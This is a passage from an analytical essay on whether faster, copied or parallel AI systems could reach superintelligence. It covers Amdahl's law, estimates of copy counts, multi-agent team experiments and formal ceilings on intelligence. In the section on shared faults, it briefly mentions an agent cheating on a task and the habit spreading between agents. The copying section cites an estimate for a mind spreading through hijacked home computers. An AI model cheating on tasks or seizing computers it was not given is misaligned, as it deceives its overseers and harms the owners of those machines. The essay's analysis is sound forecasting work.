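*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) avoids the second problem by varying the thinking time of the same models. It tested two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then began to fall. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small fall could be chance, and the evidence that accuracy levels off is stronger than the evidence that it declines.

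*GIM* (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models, which let users choose a low, medium, high or extra-high level of thinking. It measures ability in logits, a scale on which a gain of 0.42 raises a 50% chance of success to about 60%. Raising the level from low to medium added 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive tasks, 0.31 on logical reasoning and 0.17 on tasks about satisfying constraints. For OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro, raising it from high to extra-high added only 0.012, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

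So if one of these models ran a thousand times faster and used all the extra time for a longer chain of reasoning, its test answers would improve less than the speedup suggests. But the plateau depends on the model and on how it uses its time. Short test questions are also weak evidence of how a model would do on long research projects. Genewein and colleagues cite an expensive AI run that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time.

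### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. He argues that the first can happen without the second, though people often confuse them.

If a computer simulating a society of people and their world doubled in speed, the people would think faster, but their clocks, weather and conversations would speed up equally. Nobody inside could tell that anything had changed. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see people outside acting more slowly but just as intelligently.

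Hutter illustrates this with an argument that Yudkowsky based on Solomonoff's work. Every two years of their own time, digital researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, which is the pace computer engineers have long been used to. On an outside clock, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. If no physical limit intervened, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, the sum of these periods.

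Whether the members of a faster society feel any cleverer matters less to outsiders. At a thousand times human speed, the society could produce a century's worth of mathematics every five weeks either way. Hutter adds that if people are already close to an upper bound on intelligence, which he doubts, they could record such a society and follow its affairs in slow motion.

A fast AI in our world would have more time to think about each observation, but it would have to wait for the next one because its surroundings would not speed up with it. Hutter expects the extra thinking to lead to better decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what a mind can do with limited information. A simulated society can do mathematics without information from the outside world, but it needs that information to find out whether a drug works in people.

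### When thinking is not the slow part

Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on what extra processors can do, also applies to a project that alternates between thinking and waiting. If p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how much faster it gets, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-year research project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments has p = 0.9. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. The nine years of thinking shrink to just over three days, but the year of waiting remains. The mind Bostrom describes, at 10,000 times normal speed, would finish less than three days before the thousand-times-faster one. The table gives the speedup for other cases.

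| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A thousandfold faster mind is therefore worth much more than a tenfold faster one only if very little of the work is waiting. The law assumes that the project has a fixed list of steps, which a faster mind does in the same way as a slower one.

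In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) relaxes part of that assumption. In his model, progress depends on many research tasks, and researchers can partly make up for a weak result on one by doing more of another. He measures shares of spending instead of time. Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at everything they already do. Under Amdahl's law, progress would be 1.5 times faster. With the amount of substitution Jones uses in his worked examples, it would be 2.25 times faster, which is the square of 1.5.

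If AI also takes over 90% of the tasks that human researchers now do, and does them infinitely well, the limit rises to 15 under Amdahl's law and 225 in Jones's example. If it takes over only 25%, the limits are 2 and 4. The limit depends heavily on how easily one kind of research work can substitute for another, which is hard to measure. The limit also varies by field. Jones expects the largest gains where almost all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

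### Marginal returns to intelligence

Jones borrowed the question from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to production, and he proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Similarly, he argues, a very intelligent AI will run short of other things:

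- time, because cells grow and machines get built at their own pace
- data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists already have more theories than they can test
- predictability, in systems that are chaotic or very complex
- permission, where laws or people's habits slow things down
- physical possibility

Amodei imagines millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He predicts that they would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. He doubts that they could fit a century into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. By Amdahl's law, if minds working a hundred times faster sped up research only tenfold, waiting would account for about 9% of the time the work takes today. Amodei calls his estimate a guess and doesn't derive it this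 way.

He expects as much as a tenfold speedup because a few discoveries drive most of biology, and people could often have made them earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. That delay was a failure of insight that a faster or better mind might have avoided.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei discusses AIs that are close to the level of the best humans but faster, and gives no reason for progress to stop there. The reader also doubted that anyone could be confident that Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. A better mind might choose its experiments better and so need fewer of them, or replace some with simulations.

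If a mind that thinks a thousand times faster also needed fewer experiments, and so only a quarter of the waiting time, it would speed up the ten-year project 39 times instead of 9.9 times. Once thinking is fast, better judgement about what to test helps far more than extra speed. This favours quality superintelligence over speed superintelligence, although a fast mind could use its spare time to plan each experiment more carefully.

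Amodei accepts part of this reply. He expects a better mind to find ways around many bottlenecks over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace work on live animals. He also thinks many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any effect. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months. The disagreement is mostly about how much a better mind could reduce the waiting, and how soon.

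Simulation is harder to count on because it can replace an experiment only if someone understands the system well enough to model it, and scientists usually gain that understanding from experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows that the method can work very well, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

Construction times are not fixed, either. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that forecasters have focused much more on how capable AIs might become than on how hard particular technologies are to build. It cites one exception, a design by Damon Binder for a simple solar power system. He found that with abundant robot labour, such a system could double in size in weeks. Epoch AI wants similar estimates for other technologies, including for AIs that work a hundred times faster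 than people.

### Where research waits in 2026

AI has already made some ideas much quicker to produce. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team took most of a decade to work out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the result, he gave the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. According to Google DeepMind, it returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked the team's answer first. A correct hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it. A Stanford researcher chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of the AI's drugs worked in tests on human liver cells, and neither of his did. Choosing better drugs to test would reduce the number of experiments needed, but five drugs are too few to establish a difference in skill.

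In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that respondents saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI. In a 40-hour week, that would leave room for about 20% more work. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

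This is what Amdahl's law predicts when only the early stages get faster. But the evidence has weaknesses. The scientists estimated their own savings, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A longer list of untested ideas could also contain more bad ones. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

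Automated laboratories could shorten some of the waiting. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who develops AI systems for research, told Hall that such labs mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make a given cell line grow faster.

Even so, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed, all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study that Benjamin Jones helped lead, tries to estimate by how much. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with present AI, and would rise at most 15 to 16 times if AI automated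 every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios built on assumptions, not forecasts, but even the most favourable one is far below a thousandfold gain, and these fields do relatively little laboratory work.

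## Copying minds and running many at once

A company that can't make its AI think faster can still run more copies of it. Few people dispute that a digital mind could be copied, since operators already run many instances of the same language model at once. It is harder to say how many copies of a human-level mind they could run, or how much a million copies would achieve together.

### What a copy contains

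Sotala compares copying a digital mind with raising a person. A child needs two or three decades before it can do most kinds of productive work, and the first 18 years cost an American family more than $200,000. A copy has the original's skills from the start and costs only the hardware it runs on. A network connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is 140 gigabytes, in about two minutes.

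Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds, and acting quickly where suitable sensors and machines exist |
| Internal processing speed | More thinking in the same time, through faster steps or more steps side by side |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping more in mind than a person can, and memorizing large parts of the internet |
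| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running |
| Lossless replication | Copying the program and everything it has learned, with backups, pauses and restarts |
| Sharing of experience | Pooling records of what each copy did, or the training signal itself |

An operator can save a language model halfway through a task by storing its parameters, which hold what it learned in training, and its context, which is the text it has processed so far on the task. The operator can then start a hundred copies from that point and have each try a different continuation. Sotala describes a similar method for simulated people, in which an operator could save a worker who is rested and motivated, and return to that version whenever the current one gets tired. An operator could also test thousands of modifications on separate copies and keep the ones that help.

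Copying also speeds up replacement. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a mature copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted mind. An improvement to one mind could therefore reach the whole population within hours, while a better way of teaching people takes a generation to have its full effect.

Pooled learning has more limits. If the copies are identical, developers can average the changes that training makes to each one, so every copy learns from what the others did. Copies that have diverged may have to share records of their work instead, but Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to decide well. Developers of current language models also fix the parameters when training ends, so what a copy learns while working stays in its context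 unless it writes notes for the others or developers use the record in later training.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Training a language model takes about 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Generating one token takes about 2N. The computers that trained the model could therefore, in the same period, generate

6ND / 2N = 3D

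tokens. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same computers could then generate 90 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 11.6 million a second. That is enough for 1.2 million copies writing 10 tokens a second, about as fast as people read, or 230,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second. The copies can run around the clock, so 1.2 million of them would work as many hours as five million people working 40-hour weeks.

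The estimate of 1.2 million copies assumes that chips do as much arithmetic per second when generating text as in training. They usually do less, because they spend much of their time reading memory. If they do a quarter as much, the estimate falls to 290,000 copies.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies much further. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about a third of a megabyte for every token in its context. A copy working with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 33 gigabytes of memory for its context, and an H100 chip has 80. Training this model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 4,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for training. Once the parameters are loaded, those chips could hold about 8,000 copies with contexts of that length. Each copy would write about 30 tokens a second, so together they would produce about a fiftieth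 of the text that the simple calculation gives.

The figure of 8,000 is too low for newer systems, because recent chips have more memory and many recent models store less per token. The formula also counts only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more, and a company with enough chips for those stages can run more copies. Most reasonable assumptions give between about ten thousand and a few million copies, and much of the difference comes from how many tokens each copy has to keep in memory.

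Published estimates mostly fall near the top of this range. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes a company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in early 2027. In the scenario, these are equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Genewein and colleagues think companies could plausibly run hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers, immediately or after a few years. Sotala's older estimate was 12,000 copies, for a mind that spread through hijacked home computers.

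The number of copies of an AI could rise quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Universities took decades to train them. A company could multiply its copies of an AI researcher by 18 within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

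### The parallelism penalty

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together be a superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of AIs will bring dramatic gains in capability. They disagree partly about how much each additional copy contributes.

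Economists often assume that N researchers working at the same time produce N^λ times as much as one, with λ below 1. The gap between N and N^λ is the parallelism penalty, sometimes called the "stepping on toes" effect. It arises because researchers duplicate each other's work, wait for each other and spend time keeping each other informed.

| Copies | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
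| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

If λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many copies. Higher serial speed avoids this penalty, so one mind running a thousand times faster would do as much thinking as a million copies at normal speed.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarizes an essay in which Ord estimates λ for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore wrote about half as many tokens, so the group could finish in about half the time. This gives a λ of about 0.5, since 4^0.5 is 2. More generally, Ord found that ten times as many agents achieved as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70.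 Ord had hoped for a lower value because a high λ makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

The penalty applies to human organizations too. On Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence has to outperform a group of roughly 30,000 experts. A million copies that are just as good and work the same hours would outnumber that group by 33 to 1. If λ is the same for both groups, the copies would get 33^λ times as much done, which is between 5 and 12 times as much on Ord's range. Working around the clock would multiply this by about four. A million expert-level copies could therefore plausibly meet the definition, including its requirement of tenfold speed, even with the penalty.

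The weakest assumption here is that the copies are as good as experts. Human-level AI need only match the median human, and a million people of median ability would not do the work of a research field, however long they worked. The calculation also extrapolates from small groups of agents to a million. A constant λ implies that every additional copy helps at least a little, but in several experiments extra agents made the results worse.

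### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The experiments used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each team had the same total budget as the single agent it was compared with.

The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, single agents scored 0.349 on average, and teams with a coordinating agent scored 0.631, an improvement of 81%. One member could read regulatory filings while another searched the news. In Plancraft, a test of planning based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although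 the recipe took one step to find and every member could already see the inventory. Teams did at most 9% better than a single agent at web browsing, and every kind of team did slightly worse at fixing software.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. If that pattern held for better models, copies would help least with the tasks each could already do well. But Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance. The equal budgets also left each team member with fewer steps, whereas in the speed argument extra copies bring extra computation.

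In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of the same model discuss exam questions in turn. Small models did worse in groups. With larger models, performance tended to rise, peak and then fall. On abstract algebra, one model got 61% right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These percentages come from 17 questions asked three times each, so the fall from the peak is only four answers out of 51. The models were also old by 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence about how stronger ones would perform.

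A team that produces better work isn't always faster. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent. But when agents had to wait for each other's results, the team took about three and a half times longer than a single agent. Letting them work without waiting saved time but lowered the quality. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared teams' measured speed with the predictions of Amdahl's law, using programming and drawing tasks that could be split up to different degrees. As the law predicts, teams generally gained the most speed where 90% of the work could run in parallel, although the gain also depended on the model.

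### Many small teams

A hundred agents may work best when most of them are kept apart. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, including a mathematical proof and several programs that had to run as fast as possible. They compared 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Team members could post their findings on a shared forum. In every case, a program scored the attempts and only the best one counted.

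If attempts are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. This rises very slowly. The best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above it. So ten thousand times as many lone agents would not even double the gain from choosing the best.

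Having agents work together raises the average score instead. On one machine-learning task, a lone agent scored 52 on average, the best of ten lone agents scored 69, and a team of ten averaged 79. Since the ten agents worked for the same time in both cases, the team's extra ten points must have come from what they shared. Giving a lone agent more time helped much less, raising its average by less than one point between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

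Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and did 27% better on average. The largest gain was on the mathematical proof, where the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The large team scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and lower than the best of 100 lone agents on two of them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which large groups of people and of language models settled on one solution and stopped exploring others.

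Copies can also make up for a weaker model to some extent. Wang and colleagues mostly used a small open model with 27 billion parameters. Teams of this model got better results than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks, for the price of five Sol runs. But this method needs a reliable way to score attempts, and a company would find it much harder to pick the best of a million business plans than the fastest of a million programs.

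Stronger models may work better in large groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results from Anthropic in which teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept improving on 24-hour tasks as they grew from one agent to a hundred, though with diminishing returns. A formula in *AIRA_2* (2026) for AI agents that do AI research also gives diminishing returns, because performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents. The formula was built so that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents grows without limit, so it can't be used to find out whether there is a ceiling.

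The largest group of agents to produce a major result worked on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to *Avalon-M1*, around ten thousand agents ran at once and could message each other. Researchers decided which version of the problem each subgroup would work on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between subgroups. The proof shows that a very large group can do important research with some human direction. But OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much of the success came from using so many.

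### Shared blind spots and spreading faults

Copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 minds vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are identical copies that always vote the same way, the majority will be right 60% of the time.

Partial overlap does nearly as much damage. When n estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

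n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and adding more copies can't raise that number above ten. This limit applies to combining judgements about the same question. A million copies can still do a million different jobs, but they will be poor at noticing an error that all of them are inclined to make.

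Communication can make this worse. Li and colleagues cite work by Shehata and Li (2026) in which agents went along with the group's consensus even when they had worked out the right answer themselves. Genewein and colleagues list as an important open question how to defend groups of agents against persuasion cascades, in which a belief spreads from one agent to the next. Bad habits might spread in a similar way, for example if an agent saw a teammate cheat on a task and get away with it. The messages that spread good ideas through a team can also spread faults, which is another reason to keep some teams separate.

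Checking results reduces the extra work that errors cause as they pass through a team of agents. Kim and colleagues estimated that this extra work was 17 times the single-agent level when nobody checked the members' results, and about 4 times when a coordinator did. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### Organization and specialized copies

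Defenders of the speed argument can reply that copies have advantages over human organizations. Sotala notes that people in large groups have a reason to let others do the work, while copies with the same goals might make sacrifices for each other without rules forcing them to. They would also misunderstand each other less, since they use concepts in the same way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so a company would need fewer layers of management. But if a million copies each sent their leader a daily report of 100 tokens, the leader would receive 100 million tokens a day, a hundred times what fits in a context of one million tokens.

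AI may also get better at organizing itself. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because newer models have learned to divide up work themselves. If he is right, experiments with older models overstate how much coordination hinders teams of agents. It is still unclear how best to organize them. Wang and colleagues found that putting a manager in charge of a team made it perform worse, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports good results from separating agents that plan from agents that carry out the plan. Cursor suspects that this helps mainly because each agent can devote its whole context to one kind of work, and less because the agents work in parallel.

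Copies don't have to stay identical. An owner could train some to be chemists and others to be lawyers, which would reduce their shared blind spots and let each concentrate on part of a problem. According to Genewein and colleagues, most specialization among AI agents has so far been superficial. Developers give the same model different instructions, and most of the benefit comes from working in parallel. In Li and colleagues' experiment, agents with different personalities and areas of expertise showed the same rise and fall in performance as agents without them.

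Deeper specialization would require separate training, but copying gives AI a large advantage over people here. A society that wants a thousand more heart surgeons has to train a thousand people, while an AI company could train one model and copy it. That could make it practical to train specialists in fields too small to justify a human career. If the specialists all began as the same model, they might still share its deeper mistakes. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far a group built from one model can become more than the sum of its members.

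## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

Extra speed and copies matter less if something limits what a mind can achieve, but people who believe in such a limit have different obstacles in mind.

### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six limits that could stop AI systems from improving any further. The table gives an example of each.

| What imposes the ceiling | Example | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
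| Intelligence itself | In Connect Four the player who starts can always win, so even a perfect player who goes second loses to another perfect player | Nothing |
| The resources available | The best possible program for one computer can do less than the best program for a billion computers | More energy, materials or time |
| The type of hardware | Perfect vacuum tubes would still have been too big and hot for a mobile phone | A new kind of hardware |
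| The type of algorithm | A program that looks only one move ahead plays poor chess even on the fastest computer | A new kind of program |
| The training data | Cookery books don't contain the feel of well-kneaded dough | Recording what is missing |
| The AI that starts the process | An AI that can rewrite its own instructions but can't retrain itself soon runs out of improvements | A better starting point |

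An intelligence explosion could stop far below the first of these, at any of the others. Ord points out that people often assume it would stop only at the first, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two projects that began with different methods might also stop at different levels.

Human brains show that intelligence itself, and the resources inside a skull, allow at least human-level thought. Brains don't depend on silicon chips, neural networks or text from the internet, so the ceilings on those could be lower. A critic who predicts a permanent ceiling near the human level therefore needs the limit to come from intelligence itself or the available resources. The other four limits support a weaker prediction, that AI will stall until someone changes the method.

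There is certainly a ceiling on what fixed resources can achieve. In a conversation transcribed in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observes that there are only finitely many ways to choose 10^40 operations, so one of them must be the best for any given purpose.

Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* reaches the same conclusion from philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Someone could run an AI program this way with paper and pencil, perhaps a quadrillion times slower than a computer. If programmers could make the program more efficient without limit, that person would eventually produce a superintelligence's answers in real time at only a few steps a second. Since this is impossible, there must be a limit to how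 much intelligence each step can provide.

Neither argument shows how close today's programs are to the best possible ones, but past progress gives a rough idea of how far away earlier programs were. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for a decade, the trend Genewein and colleagues use, then programs at the start of the decade needed about 59,000 times as much computation as those at the end to get the same result. The early programs were at least that far from the best possible, though some already seemed impressive at the time.

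### Why the choice of scale matters

A flat line on a chart can mean that an AI has stopped improving, or only that the scale has no room left to show improvement. Ord uses chess to show how much the scale matters. In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year for 12 years, its progress is linear when measured by rating, but exponential when measured by its odds against an opponent of fixed strength, which become a thousand times better over that period.

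Whether progress is slowing down can also depend on the scale. If the program's yearly gains fell from 100 points to 90 and then to 80, its rating would be rising more slowly, but its odds would still rise by more each year than the year before.

If the program stopped improving altogether, both charts would go flat. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Elo ratings and odds are similar, but accuracy and the average time between failures are not, because accuracy can't exceed 100% while the time between failures can grow without bound. The table shows how this affects a 1,000-step job in which any error ruins the result.

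| Accuracy on each step | Average steps between errors | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |

The last two improvements together add less than one percentage point of accuracy, which would barely show on a chart. But they turn an AI that nearly always fails at the job into one that nearly always succeeds. So a model that seems to have reached a ceiling on a test may still be getting much more useful.

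The opposite mistake is to treat unbounded growth on a scale as proof that intelligence has no ceiling. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the computer tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Ord notes that even an infinite score would only mean that an AI could do tasks of that type with perfect reliability. It could still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

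Brock (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. An IQ score shows where a person ranks in a group, and the scale has no zero, so someone with a score of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence can only be ranked, then "ten times smarter than a human" has no clear meaning.

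This objection doesn't rule out a ceiling, since a ranking can have a top, but it makes it harder to say how far above us the top is. One solution is to measure the gap in human effort, as Genewein and colleagues do when they define superintelligence by how many experts it can outperform and how many years those experts have. That measure has a clear meaning only for tasks that people could eventually finish.

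In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to build a scale that doesn't depend on people. He had an AI invent rules for generating sequences, such as taking the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, and asked twelve language models to continue the sequences. Producing a sequence from a rule is easy, but recovering the rule from the sequence is often very hard, so a weak model can set and check puzzles that a much stronger one can't solve.

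He measures a puzzle's difficulty in bits. For any hint that leads a small reference model to the right answer, he adds the hint's information content to the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes on the way. The puzzle's difficulty is the lowest such total. Each extra bit doubles the amount of searching, so ten extra bits mean about a thousand times as much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model he tested, had an estimated success rate of one half on puzzles of about 160 bits and one third at 190 bits. The hardest puzzle with a confirmed answer measured 380 bits. This suggests there was plenty of room to improve on the best AI tested, at least on this kind of puzzle. But only 51 puzzles passed every check, few were that hard, and no people took the test. The scale also depends on which small model serves as the reference. With a different one, the hardest puzzle measured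 only 187 bits.

### A formal upper bound

The best-known attempt to define the top of the scale mathematically comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that makes observations and chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a job. The score of an agent π is

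Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

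Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that make the simpler guess score higher under this weighting.

Systems that can handle a wide range of environments score higher. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played at world-champion level but would score very low because it could do nothing else. A crude program that only kept statistics on which actions had worked would score higher, since it could find simple patterns in a great many environments.

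The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, it considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It then works out where every possible course of action might lead and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI's prediction method, which Solomonoff invented, makes the fewest mistakes on average across all those environments. That sets a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of data.

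AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Weaker versions can run and improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily. Christiano guesses that a perfect decision-maker would have to simulate every universe it might be in, which would be far too slow for any physical machine. The ceiling for real machines must therefore be lower than AIXI.

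Even a perfect reasoner can fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. After a few rounds, any intelligent player would always say yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck, while AIXI, which could not know the plan, would probably be shot.

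### What the formal bound leaves open

The definition guarantees a ceiling on intelligence. No agent can score above 1, because neither the sum of the weights nor the total reward in any environment can exceed 1. But the definition doesn't show how far below that ceiling humans are. Legg and Hutter say they don't know the human score, and suggest that it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses.

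Even if someone measured the human score, it could be misleading. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Two agents could therefore have almost equal scores even if one was far better at everything complicated. Accuracy has the same problem. People might score within 1% of AIXI and still have enormous room to improve at science or engineering.

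A more technical objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore this, but it matters in the Legg-Hutter score, where a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of language can distort agents' scores. For example, an environment might give full reward forever if an agent's first action is to press a red button, and no reward otherwise. A language contrived to describe this environment very briefly could give it 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that pressed the button first would then score above 0.999, and every other agent below 0.001. With the right contrived language, AIXI scores close to zero, and an agent that does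 nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Even if they are right, the formal ceiling depends on a judgement about which languages are reasonable.

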